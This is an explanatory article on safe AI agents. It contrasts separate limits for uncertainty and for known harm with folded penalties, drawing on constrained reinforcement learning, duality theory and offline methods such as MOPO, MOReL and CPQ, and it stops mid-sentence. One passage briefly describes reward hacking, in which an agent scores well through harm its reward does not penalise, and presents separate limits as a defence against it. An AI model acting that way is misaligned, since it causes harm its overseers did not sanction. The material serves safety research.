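# Separate Limits for Uncertainty and for Known Harm in Safe AI Agents

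## What separates not knowing an outcome from knowing that it is harmful?

An AI agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a robot that drives along a pavement or a language model that operates software. Its designers may want to hold it back from an action either because nobody can predict the result well, or because people can predict it well enough and object to it. Some designs measure and limit the two separately. An uncertainty limit caps how far the agent may act where its model of the outcome is unreliable, and a harm limit caps the outcomes that people have specified as harmful. Other designs add both into a single penalty, which is simpler to build but doesn't show which reason held the agent back.

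The idea of setting separate limits for uncertainty and known harm has no standard name. The evidence for and against it comes from research on parts of the idea, in fields such as constrained reinforcement learning, safe exploration and uncertainty quantification.

### A robot with a reward and a limit

Suppose a delivery robot carries meals across a town and must choose a route for each trip. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns from the results of its own actions, the robot's state is its situation at a given moment, consisting of where it is, how much charge it has left and how crowded the pavement is. An action is anything the robot can do next, such as turning into the market street. A policy is the rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state. The reward is a number that scores each step, high for a meal delivered hot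 and low for a late one. Bista (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, writes these as s, a, π and r, the field's usual letters. When the chance of each next state depends only on the current state and action, the set-up is a Markov decision process.

A designer could subtract points from the reward for every collision, but then enough fast deliveries would pay for one. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) keeps harm in a separate account. It adds cost functions $c_1, \dots, c_m$, gives each its own limit $d_i$, and asks for the policy that solves

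$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C_i(\pi) \le d_i \quad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, m,$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the expected total reward of a trip under the policy and $C_i(\pi)$ is the expected total of the i-th cost. For the robot, $c_1$ might be 1 when it injures somebody and 0 otherwise, while $c_2$ is 1 when it forces a pedestrian off the pavement. The standard reference is Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, which its publisher, Routledge, describes as a study of a single controller with several objectives, such as low delays and high throughput. Zheng and Ratliff (2020), in *Constrained Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning*, use the same form with long-run averages per step in place of totals.

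In an invented example, the market street earns a reward of 10 per trip and forces a pedestrian off the pavement on 12% of trips. The canal path earns 6, with a rate of 2%. If the limit $d_2$ on this rate is 0.05, always taking the market street exceeds it, and always taking the canal path earns less than the limit allows. The best policy takes the market street on a random 30% of trips, for an expected rate of exactly 0.05 and an expected reward of 7.2. Such randomness is typical of CMDPs. Zheng and Ratliff point out that an ordinary Markov decision process always has a best policy that involves no chance, whereas a CMDP may not.

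The example also shows a weakness of the limit, which applies only to the average cost. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) describes a policy with zero cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, so it passes a limit of 25, although one episode in ten has a cost four times that limit. Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, consider averages unfit for settings like planetary exploration, where one violation can end the mission. They instead limit the cost of every step. The robot could not use the market street at all under that kind of rule.

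The design separates what people want from what they object to. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) describes this separation as a defence against reward hacking, in which an agent scores well by doing something harmful that its reward did not penalise. But the formula uses the true probabilities and costs, which a robot new to the town does not know, and it has no term for that ignorance.

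### Two kinds of not knowing

Researchers usually divide uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the world that remains however much data anyone gathers, while epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge and can be reduced with more data. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) traces the terms to two old interpretations of probability, as the stable frequency of an event and as a degree of belief. Machine learning researchers adopted the distinction partly because of safety requirements, which *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) lists among the reasons a single notion of probability came to seem inadequate.

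For an agent with a harm limit, this distinction determines whether a danger counts as uncertainty or as known harm. The company forecasts a 5% chance of injury on each of two more routes. Long records for the hill road show that one trip in twenty injures someone, and nothing in the robot's state helps predict which trips will. No robot has ever used the quarry lane. The company estimates a 5% chance that the lane has a broken gate that would make an injury certain, and a 95% chance that it is harmless.

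A standard formula splits the total uncertainty of such a forecast:

$$H(Y \mid D) = \mathbb{E}\,[H(Y \mid J, D)] + I(J; Y \mid D).$$

Here Y is the outcome (injury or no injury), D is the data so far, and J is the hidden fact that would settle what the route is really like. H is entropy, which measures unpredictability. The first term on the right is the aleatoric part, the unpredictability that would remain for somebody who knew J. The term $I(J;Y \mid D)$, called mutual information, measures the epistemic part by how much learning J would reduce unpredictability. Both routes have a total of about 0.29 bits. It is all aleatoric on the hill road and all epistemic on the quarry lane, where one look at the gate would change the forecast to either 0% or 100%.

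So the hill road's known 5% chance of injury counts as harm. The company understands the road and only has to decide whether one injury in twenty trips is tolerable, which it presumably isn't. The quarry lane's 5% counts as uncertainty until somebody inspects the gate. Both routes have an expected injury cost of 0.05, so a limit on expected cost, computed from the company's own beliefs, treats them the same.

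Often the company could not honestly put even a rough figure on the lane. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. The hill road fits Knight's definition of risk well.

More data does not always reduce epistemic uncertainty, contrary to the textbook definitions, and this matters for any robot that learns while it operates. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves this with a small example. All the training data come from one region, where the outcome is a fair coin flip unrelated to a hidden bit J. In a second region, the outcome equals J. The epistemic uncertainty about the second region is one bit, and it stays at one bit however many observations are collected from the first, because none of them carries any information about J.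 A single observation from the second region removes the uncertainty completely.

In the robot's town, J could be whether a footbridge ices over in winter. The company learns nothing about this from summer trips, however many the robot makes. Young also works out the case where a small fraction η of the data comes from the right region. The number of observations needed then grows roughly as 1/η. If one trip in a thousand falls on a freezing morning, the company will learn almost nothing about ice from a few hundred trips.

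Young therefore splits epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data can remove and a part that needs data from somewhere else. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) uses a different argument to reach a similar rule, that uncertainty is reducible only relative to a stated resource, such as more data, extra sensors or a richer model. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) observes that even the boundary between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty can shift, since a richer model may explain what a simpler one had to treat as noise. If the injuries on the hill road clustered around school closing time, a model that included the hour would let the robot predict and avoid some of that 5%. The distinction still holds, but a designer who writes an uncertainty limit has to say what would lift it.

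### Acceptable, harmful and undetermined

An agent that estimates a cost from data ends up with an interval, not a number. Let the interval be [l, u] and let h be the most cost that people will accept from one action. Then there are three cases:

- if u ≤ h, the whole interval lies within the limit and the action is known to be acceptable;
- if l > h, the whole interval lies beyond the limit and the action is known to be harmful;
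- if l ≤ h < u, the limit falls inside the interval and the action is undetermined.

This way of sorting comes from a problem in environmental monitoring. *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation* (2013) concerns a mobile sensor that maps where the algae in a lake exceed a threshold. Its algorithm classifies a location as above or below the threshold once the location's confidence interval lies entirely on one side. It leaves every other location unclassified and measures the most ambiguous one next.

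The width of the interval depends on how often the agent has tried the action. In Zheng and Ratliff's method the true average cost lies, with high probability, within $\sqrt{L/2N}$ of the observed average, where N is the number of tries and L is a logarithmic term that grows as the designer demands more confidence. For a single route that the company checks once, L = 8 gives better than 99.9% confidence and a half-width of $2/\sqrt{N}$. With the rate of pedestrians forced off the pavement as the cost, and h = 0.05, the company's records might look like this:

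| Route | Trips | Observed rate | Interval [l, u] | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canal path | 10,000 | 0.02 | [0, 0.04] | acceptable |
| Market street | 2,500 | 0.12 | [0.08, 0.16] | harmful |
| Footbridge | 100 | 0.03 | [0, 0.23] | undetermined |

The footbridge's observed rate is within the limit, but the route is undetermined because a hundred trips are too few to rule out a rate of 20%. If the rate were still 0.03 after 10,000 trips, the interval would be [0.01, 0.05] and the footbridge would just qualify. If the rate had risen to 0.08, the interval would be [0.06, 0.10] and the footbridge would move into the same category as the market street. A route whose true rate exactly equals the limit might never leave the middle category. The lake algorithm therefore allows a small tolerance ε, so that a location counts as below the threshold once u − ε ≤ h, though it may then misclassify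 locations within ε of the threshold.

A robot that follows Wachi and colleagues' rule checks only the upper end of the interval, u. It may take an action if u is within the threshold, and it makes an emergency stop if no action qualifies. It refuses both the market street and the footbridge, although the company has evidence from 2,500 trips against one and hardly any evidence about the other.

Car-safety engineers have the closest thing to an established vocabulary for this distinction. *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers* (Becker, Brewer and Yount, 2020), a report for the US road-safety regulator, describes PAS 21448, a 2019 specification that sorts driving scenarios into known-safe, known-unsafe, unknown-unsafe and unknown-safe. Testing and analysis move scenarios from unknown-unsafe to known-unsafe, and an effective countermeasure then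 moves them to known-safe. The experts interviewed for the report doubted that anyone could ever empty the unknown-unsafe category. The scheme has four categories, where the interval test has three, because it covers whether a scenario is actually safe as well as what the designers know. The robot cannot tell an unknown-safe footbridge from an unknown-unsafe one.

### Where each limit comes from and how long it lasts

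In the table, new trips change l and u but not h. If the town decided to tolerate a rate of 0.20, the market street would become acceptable without any new deliveries, while the footbridge would remain undetermined. If the town instead tightened the limit to 0.03, the canal path would go from acceptable to undetermined. A stricter harm limit can therefore require more data where the existing evidence had been sufficient.

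Safe-learning methods have the same asymmetry. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) requires the expected cost to stay at or below a fixed number d in every episode, including the earliest, when the agent knows least about how its surroundings respond. The algorithm tests each policy against a set of sampled models that are all still plausible. As data come in, the models agree more closely and the agent can use policies it previously had to avoid, but d stays the same.

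An uncertainty limit should therefore stop restricting an action once the right evidence arrives. It may loosen unevenly, and it may tighten again. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* notes that more data can make an overconfident model more uncertain while bringing it closer to reality, and a week of roadworks could make a familiar street unfamiliar again. A harm limit lasts until whoever set it changes it. Evidence can prompt that change, as when a run of injuries persuades a council to lower a speed limit, but the old limit stays in place until the council votes.

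Real limits on delivery robots depend on things that no robot could learn from its sensors. In *New regulations could be coming for delivery robots in Miami-Dade County*, Cabrera (2026) reported in November that the Florida county was considering speed limits for the robots and restrictions on idling and on where they may operate. The plan failed within weeks, after commissioners learned that regulating the robots would cost more than the county would collect in fees, which county code forbids (*Cost barriers bury food delivery robot regulations*, Miami Today, 2026).

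People also choose how much uncertainty to tolerate. Somebody at the delivery company picked 99.9% confidence, and a lower level would give narrower intervals and fewer undetermined routes. Both limits thus involve a human decision, and people can be unsure about the norm itself as well as about the facts. The limits differ in what can bring an action within them. Well-chosen trips might be enough to bring the footbridge within the uncertainty limit. More trips down the market street would only measure its harm more precisely, and the robot could use that street only if somebody made it safer or the town accepted more harm.

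## What changes when both are folded into one penalty?

Once the delivery company has separate scores for harm and uncertainty, it must decide how to use them to restrain the robot. Let $H(\pi)$ be the expected harm of a policy π (H no longer stands for entropy), $U(\pi)$ the epistemic uncertainty of the actions it selects, and $J(\pi)$ its expected reward, as before. The company can subtract both scores from the reward, use uncertainty to tighten a single limit on harm, or give each score its own limit. The first two options are forms of folding, which means merging uncertainty and harm into one penalty, cost function or failure set.

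### One penalty, a worst-case limit or two limits

The one-penalty design solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; J(\pi) - w_H H(\pi) - w_U U(\pi),$$

where the weights $w_H$ and $w_U$ convert harm and uncertainty into units of reward. No limit appears in the formula, so enough reward can pay for uncertainty as well as for harm.

*BCPPO* (2026) is a training method of roughly this kind. It trains an ensemble of cost critics, which are models that each predict the future harm cost of an action, and uses their disagreement as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. The training objective adds one term for predicted cost to another for disagreement. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) describes a score that shrinks an action's estimated value as uncertainty grows. One coefficient controls the score's overall sensitivity to two quite different inputs, the model's own uncertainty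 and the disagreement among simulated human raters about what deserves a reward.

The worst-case design keeps a harm limit but applies it to a pessimistic estimate:

$$\max_{\pi}\; J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad H(\pi) + \kappa\, U(\pi) \le d_H.$$

Here κ sets how much harm the company assumes for each unit of uncertainty. The left side plays the same role as u, the upper end of the robot's confidence interval. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* uses this form when the agent has to learn how much harm its actions cause, and raises the predicted harm in proportion to the epistemic uncertainty. A more general version requires the harm to stay within $d_H$ under every model of the town that the data have not ruled out.

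The two-limit design never adds the scores:

$$\max_{\pi}\; J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad H(\pi) \le d_H \quad \text{and} \quad U(\pi) \le d_U.$$

### Four routes

Suppose the robot must pick one of four routes and keep to it. The company applies its limits to each route and doesn't let the robot randomise between them. Many operators would insist on that, since randomising raises questions of accountability and explainability, as the blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) points out. The figures in this example are invented.

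| Route | Reward | H | U | H + U | H + U ≤ 1 | H ≤ 0.2 and U ≤ 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 | admits | bars |
| B | 10 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | admits | admits |
| C | 6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | admits | admits |
| D | 12 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.7 | bars | bars |
| D, after more data | 12 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 | admits | bars |

The company knows route A well and knows it does harm. Route B is probably harmless, but hardly anyone has tried it. The folded limit gives each route a score of 1.0 and allows both. They also earn the same reward, so the robot has no reason to prefer one to the other.

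Route D fails the folded limit at first. Then the company collects data, D's uncertainty falls from 0.9 to 0.2, and its score falls to 1.0. The limit now allows D, and the robot takes it because D has the highest reward. Yet the company has learned only that D is about as harmful as it seemed. The separate limits bar A and D throughout, and the robot takes B before and after the new data.

The problem is partly that the threshold of 1 is five times the harm limit. A worst-case design that kept the threshold at 0.2 would never admit D, because uncertainty can only add to D's harm of 0.8. But it would also exclude B, leaving the robot with C and a reward of 6. With equal weight on harm and uncertainty, any threshold high enough to admit B also admits A.

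Unequal weights can produce the right results for the routes in the table. Under the rule H + 0.5U ≤ 0.6, B and C pass and A and D fail, even after D's uncertainty falls. But a route with a harm of 0.55, nearly three times the harm limit, would also pass if its uncertainty were 0.05. To rule out every route above the harm limit, the company must return to a threshold of 0.2, and B then passes only if the weight on uncertainty is at most 1/9. At a weight of 1/9, a route with a harm of 0.18 and an uncertainty of 0.5 fails, although it meets both separate limits. On a chart of harm against uncertainty, two limits enclose a rectangle, while a folded limit encloses a triangle whose sloping side allows more harm as uncertainty falls.

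### The price of a limit

The best reply to the case for separation is that the company can keep one penalty and only needs better weights. Optimisation theory supports this reply.

A Lagrange multiplier is the weight on a constraint in the optimisation, and it measures how much reward the agent would gain per unit if the limit were loosened slightly. Under the limit of 0.05, the robot takes the market street (reward 10, harm rate 0.12) on a random 30% of trips and the canal path (reward 6, harm rate 0.02) on the rest, for an average reward of 7.2. If the town raised the limit to 0.06, the robot could take the market street on 40% of trips and earn 7.6. Raising the limit by 0.01 therefore adds 0.4 to the reward, so the multiplier is 40.

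The multiplier λ turns the limit into a price in a formula known as the Lagrangian:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(C(\pi) - d\big).$$

With λ = 40, the market street scores 10 − 40 × 0.07 = 7.2, and the canal path scores 6 + 40 × 0.03 = 7.2. The best score without any limit then equals the best reward under the limit. At other values of λ the best score is higher, for instance 8.6 at λ = 20 and 9 at λ = 100. The dual problem is to find the λ that makes this best score lowest. In some optimisation problems, even that lowest value is above the true constrained optimum. The difference is called the duality gap, and it is zero here.

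Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that the same holds for constrained reinforcement learning, provided that rewards and costs are bounded, the agent may randomise, and some policy meets every limit with room to spare (Slater's condition). The proof relies on the fact that for any two policies there is a third whose state and action frequencies are a blend of theirs, so its reward and costs are blends too. Each further loosening of a limit by the same amount therefore adds no more reward than the one before, which leaves no duality gap.

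With two limits there are two multipliers, and the theorem still applies if the company scores uncertainty step by step, as it does harm. If it sets $w_H$ and $w_U$ to the multipliers, the two-limit optimum will be among the best policies of the one-penalty design. In the four-route example, weights of 4 on harm and 2 on uncertainty work even without randomising. B scores 10 − 0.4 − 1.8 = 7.8, against 7.0 for D, 6.2 for A and 5.4 for C. Paternain and colleagues say that weights and limits trace the same Pareto front, the set of policies that cannot do better on one score without doing worse on another. They add that a weight is not simply related to the limit it enforces, and that limits are often much easier to specify.

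The reply does not carry over to the worst-case design. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) constructed a two-state example in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*. The agent earns its reward in one state and must spend some time in the other to meet a constraint. One action moves it to the other state with a probability that the designer knows only as a range. The reward is lowest if the agent leaves the rewarding state often, but the constraint is hardest to meet if it leaves rarely. No single model is the worst for both, and there is a duality gap, which disappears when the probability is known exactly. *Primal-Only Actor Critic Algorithm for Robust Constrained Average Cost MDPs* (2025) attributes the difficulty to blending policies, which can fail when each policy has its own worst case.

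Limits on something other than an expected total can also cause trouble. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that there is a gap when the limit applies to the peak cost, using an example with one decision state and two actions. A company that limits how bad the worst moment of a trip can be therefore can't assume that some set of weights will reproduce that limit.

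### Can one reward replace the limits?

The one-penalty design relies on Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which holds that any goal can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of a single reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, by Bowling, Martin and colleagues, sets out to specify the conditions goals must meet for this to be true. Constrained Markov decision processes (CMDPs) test the hypothesis because they use several scores instead of a single reward.

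When the robot's penalty is 40, the market street, the canal path and every mixture of the two score the same. A robot that takes the market street every day therefore gets the best possible score under the single reward, even though its rate of 0.12 is more than twice the limit. At 39 it always takes the market street, and at 41 it always takes the canal path, so no penalty makes it settle on 30%.

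Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023), in *ReLOAD*, call the belief that the right multipliers solve the problem "the scalarization fallacy". Adding penalties to the reward still leaves an ordinary Markov decision process, which never needs a random policy. If the limits can only be met efficiently by randomising, the right policy may tie for best under the single reward, but that reward can't distinguish it from the other tied policies. The exception is when a limit is so strict or so loose that one score dominates. Avoiding randomness altogether can also sacrifice a lot of reward. The robot would have to stay on the canal path and earn 6 instead of 7.2, and *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* shows that the loss can be as large as the difference between the best and the worst policy.

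*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and otherwise as much time as possible at a third place between them. Choosing at random between the two available moves in every state solves the problem, but no weighted reward singles out this policy. If both regions carry weights below 1, the robot spends half its time at the middle place, which is the most it can, and at least one region gets less than the required third. If one region has the largest weight and that weight exceeds 1, the robot stays there permanently. If both weights equal 1, every policy earns the same reward. The duality gap in this problem is zero, so the right weights exist, but they don't determine which policy the robot should follow.

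*Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) states that stationary rewards, which stay the same over time, cannot express every problem in a class that includes CMDPs. A reward that changes can do more. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues keep updating the multipliers while the robot works. A region's multiplier rises while the robot neglects that region and falls once the robot has spent more than the required time there. During training, the robot learns how to respond to different multiplier values. In a simulation with four regions that required 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of the robot's time, all 100 runs met the requirements.

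Multipliers that change during training can make an agent's behavior unstable. Moskovitz and colleagues trained a simulated walker to keep its height below a limit. The learning looked stable when averaged over several runs, but within a single run the walker swung between walking normally and lying on the ground. They damped the swings with an update that doubles the current gradient and subtracts the previous one. The two-limit design thus requires engineering work that a fixed penalty avoids.

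### Why the weights must follow the data

In the four-route example, with weights of 4 on harm and 2 on uncertainty, the robot chose B while D's uncertainty was 0.9. If D's uncertainty falls to 0.2, its score rises from 7.0 to 8.4 and overtakes B's 7.8. The robot then switches to a route with four times the permitted harm, although neither the weights nor the harm has changed. To keep it on B, the company must raise the harm weight above about 4.86.

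A company that foresaw this could have set the harm weight to 8 from the start. The robot would then stay on B, but routes would also lose points for harm that the limit permits. Suppose a fifth route, E, has a reward of 10.5, a harm of 0.2 and an uncertainty of 0.9. E is within both limits and has a higher reward than B, but with weights of 8 for harm and 2 for uncertainty, it scores 7.1 and B scores 7.4.

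Dropping the uncertainty term would work better in this case. The limit U ≤ 1 rules out no routes, so its multiplier is zero, and a harm weight of 4 on its own keeps the robot on B before and after the new data. But a designer who relies on this has to notice when the uncertainty limit begins to matter.

Suppose it does matter, and the company requires an average uncertainty of at most 0.5. The robot may now randomise between B and C, which have the same harm. As trips on B accumulate, B's uncertainty falls:

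| B's uncertainty | Share of trips on B | Expected reward | Multiplier on uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50% | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.7 | 67% | 8.7 | 6.7 |
| 0.6 | 80% | 9.2 | 8.0 |
| 0.4 | 100% | 10.0 | 0 |

The limit stays at 0.5 in every row. The correct weight rises, because each unit of permitted uncertainty allows more trips on B, and then drops to zero once B meets the limit on its own. If a company left the weight at 5, its robot would use B every day as soon as B's uncertainty fell below 0.9, and its average uncertainty would be well above the limit.

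Calvo-Fullana and colleagues explain that, in general, suitable weights depend on the probabilities with which actions lead to new states, which the agent does not know in advance. Every revision of its estimates can therefore change the weights. Experiments with harm costs show that suitable weights are hard to guess beforehand. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a test of fixed multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000 in five simulated environments. The largest multiplier that preserved more than 75% of the unpenalised return ranged from 1 to 30. When the method adjusted the multiplier itself, the average value peaked early, at between 25% and 46% of that maximum, and then declined slowly.

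The usual rule for such adjustments is

$$\lambda_H \leftarrow \max\{0,\; \lambda_H + \eta\,(H - d_H)\},$$

with a matching rule for uncertainty, where η is a step size. The weight rises while harm exceeds its limit and falls when there is slack. The rule needs $d_H$ to work. A penalty whose weights keep up with the data is therefore a way of running the two-limit design, and somebody still has to write down both limits. The duality argument defends that arrangement well, but it gives no support to weights that a designer picks once and leaves alone.

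### The case against fixed penalties

Fixed penalty weights are nevertheless common in deep learning. In *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue that they are often the wrong default for non-negotiable requirements. The paper covers constraints in general and does not single out uncertainty.

A single penalty can't always replace a limit. One counterexample is the problem of minimising cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ ε, where ε lies between 0 and 1. The answer is x = arcsin ε, which uses up the limit exactly. The penalised version minimises cos x + c sin x. For any c below 1 its answer is π/2, which breaks the limit, and for any c above 1 its answer is 0, which satisfies the limit but makes cos x larger than necessary. At c = 1 these two answers tie, so no value of c singles out arcsin ε,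 not even the correct Lagrange multiplier. This doesn't contradict the zero duality gap, because that theorem assumes the agent can blend policies, and here x must be a single number.

The same problem arises when the robot may not randomise. Suppose that, besides the market street and the canal path, it can take a towpath with a reward of 7 and a rate of exactly 0.05. Under the limit of 0.05, the towpath is the best single route, but it doesn't score highest at any penalty weight. The market street scores highest below 40 and the canal path above 40. At 40, the towpath scores 7 and the other two score 7.2.

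Ramirez and colleagues also argue that a penalty coefficient takes many training runs to tune. It sets a trade-off rather than a level, so engineers have to find it by trial and error, and each trial is a full training run. They needed seven runs to make a small image classifier use at most half of its connections, to within a percentage point. In another test, a classifier had to give one class an average predicted probability of at least 70%. None of 20 penalty coefficients landed on the target, and the closest reached 75% with an accuracy of 74%. A Lagrangian method hit the target with 15 of the same 20 values, used as step sizes for the multiplier, and reached an accuracy of 84%. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a coefficient that worked. The tests are small, one of them with only 400 data points, but they illustrate why a step size is easier to choose than a coefficient,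 since a poor step size slows the search for the right answer while a poor coefficient changes the problem being solved.

Their remaining argument is about accountability. Somebody who wants to relax a constraint has to change a stated number, such as a harm limit of 0.2, whereas a penalty can be relaxed by lowering a coefficient, which can pass for routine tuning. In the folded route example, new data on D relaxes the effective harm limit without anyone deciding to relax it.

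Ramirez and colleagues also give reasons to use penalties. Some quantities are preferences with no natural threshold, so a hard limit would impose a sharper distinction than the problem warrants. Fixed penalties fit standard training software and often give adequate results. Constrained training can oscillate, and a model that meets a limit on its training data may break it in use, though penalties have that weakness too. These points apply more to uncertainty than to harm. A town can usually say how many injuries it will accept, but an ensemble's disagreement has no obvious unit, and a company may be unable to justify limiting it to 0.5 rather than 0.6.

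The criticism does not extend to classical penalties, which apply only to the amount by which a score exceeds its limit. In the four-route example, such a penalty would penalise A for 0.7 units of excess harm, D for 0.6, and B and C for none. With a weight of 4, D scores 9.6 and B scores 10, and more data about D's uncertainty cannot change that. The robot still maximises a single number, but that number is still calculated using the harm limit of 0.2.

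## Why do many safe-learning methods treat the unknown as unsafe?

An agent that maximises a predicted score tends to choose options whose predicted scores are too high. Suppose the delivery company has records of past trips and a model that predicts the reward of 100 untried routes. Each route would actually earn 5, but the predictions contain independent random errors with a standard deviation of 2. The route with the highest prediction will then appear to earn about 10, as much as the market street, so a robot that relies on the model will take it and earn only 5.

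Researchers call this model exploitation. It is most serious in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed set of records and can't correct a mistake by trying the action. The same problem arises with harm, because an untried route looks attractive when the model underestimates its risk. A direct remedy is to lower the score of any option where the model is uncertain, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as common practice in offline methods that learn a model.

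### Lowering the reward where the model may be wrong

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, replaced the reward $r$ with

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a),$$

where $u$ is an upper bound on the model's error about the next state and λ is now a weight on uncertainty. The model overestimates a policy's total reward because, at each step, it may predict a better next state than the agent will really reach. If λu is at least as large as the possible overestimate at every step, the penalised total can't exceed the true one. The agent then maximises a figure that reality will match or beat.

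This guarantee requires a large weight. Let γ be the discount factor, a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If rewards never exceed 10 and γ is 0.99, the proof sets the weight λ at 990, so an error bound of 0.01 subtracts 9.9 points from the reward at each step. In practice nobody has a valid error bound, and Yu and colleagues let the user choose λ. They train an ensemble in which each model predicts a spread of next states, and take the largest predicted spread as $u$. They intend $u$ to capture both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, so a route with well-documented randomness loses points just as an unexplored one does.

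The penalty can greatly improve or worsen performance. In one test, a simulated four-legged robot had to run at an angle of 30 degrees after learning only from records of running straight ahead. It scored 2,531 with the penalty and 14 without it, while the best run in the records scored 2,312. MOPO had the highest average score on six of 12 standard datasets. But on a dataset for a hopping robot that included expert demonstrations, it scored 24 on a scale where an expert scores 100. The same algorithm without the penalty scored 56, and imitating the records scored 112. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) notes that MOPO often fails to recover expert performance from data that contain it.

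MOPO is simple because any reinforcement learning algorithm can maximise the adjusted reward. But if an algorithm is trained on that reward alone, its output doesn't show whether a route scored badly because it earns little reward or because the model's predictions about it are uncertain. The chemotherapy paper expresses the value of a policy as an expected sum of rewards and a separate expected sum of penalties. A designer who estimated both sums would keep that information but would have to train another predictor.

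In *MOReL*, Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020) instead drew a hard boundary between known and unknown. A detector labels a state-action pair as known if it can guarantee that the model's error there is below a set tolerance, and as unknown otherwise. In the planning model, every unknown pair leads to an extra state called HALT, which the agent can never leave. The main theorem sets the reward in HALT to the lowest that the real environment could give, so the planner treats any unknown pair as leading to the worst possible reward at every later step.

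In return, performance in the planning model is approximately a lower bound on performance in the real world. Kidambi and colleagues also proved that no offline algorithm can improve much on MOReL's worst-case guarantee, and in their experiments MOReL had the best results in 12 of 20 benchmark settings. They point out that the detector may label a region unknown even though the model is accurate there, because it tests whether that accuracy can be guaranteed. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the usual practical test, which is whether the ensemble's disagreement exceeds a threshold.

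A designer can still check MOReL's detector separately, but can't tell from the planner's value for a route whether that route ends in real losses or in HALT. MOPO's softer penalty lets an agent cross a little unfamiliar ground and return, which is impossible with HALT. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses a hard boundary. It ends simulated runs when they enter an unknown region, but gives zero reward from then on instead of a large negative one.

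### Giving unfamiliar actions a harmful score

Neither MOPO nor MOReL has a harm limit, so a robot trained with either would happily use the well-documented market street. Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021), in *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, added one. They considered an agent that must learn from fixed records and keep its expected total cost below a limit $l$. The obvious design uses two limits:

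$$C(\pi) \le l \quad \text{and} \quad D(\pi, \pi_\beta) \le \xi,$$

where $\pi_\beta$ is the pattern of choices in the records and $D$ measures how far the new policy departs from it. Xu and colleagues argue that the two limits can conflict when the records include harmful behaviour.

Suppose half the recorded trips used the market street (harm rate 12%) and half used the canal path (2%). If the robot may change these shares by at most ten percentage points, it must use the market street for at least 40% of trips. Its harm rate will then be at least 6%, above the 5% limit. Deleting the market street trips from the records would remove this conflict, but the robot would lose its best-paid trips, even though it could have used the market street for 30% of trips and stayed within the limit.

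The argument is sound for this measure of closeness, but it doesn't apply to every uncertainty limit. The company has thousands of records for both streets, so its model is reliable on either, however often the robot chooses them. A limit based only on whether the records cover an action would allow both streets, and the harm limit would then determine how often the robot uses each. Xu and colleagues' own method, CPQ, uses this kind of coverage test, but it feeds the result into the cost estimate instead of setting a separate limit.

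The coverage test uses a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input into a short code and then reconstructs the input from that code. Here the input is a recorded action, and the network is also given the state in which the agent took it. Training pushes the codes of familiar actions towards a standard bell curve. If an action's code differs from that curve by more than a threshold, CPQ flags the action as out of distribution (OOD), meaning unlike the training data.

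CPQ then trains a cost critic $Q_c$ by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Q_c - \mathcal{T}^{\pi} Q_c)^2\big] - \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \nu}\big[Q_c(s,a)\big].$$

The first term keeps the critic consistent with the recorded costs, since $\mathcal{T}^{\pi} Q_c$ is the cost of one recorded step plus the discounted predicted cost of the remaining steps. The second term raises the predicted cost of the flagged actions, ν. The weight α adjusts automatically until those predictions exceed a target, which Xu and colleagues set at 1.5 times the limit $l$. If the robot's limit is 0.05, an unfamiliar footbridge gets a predicted cost of at least about 0.075, whatever its real cost.

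Finally, CPQ learns the value of each action from its immediate reward and the value of what the agent does next, but it counts the next action only if its predicted cost is within the limit:

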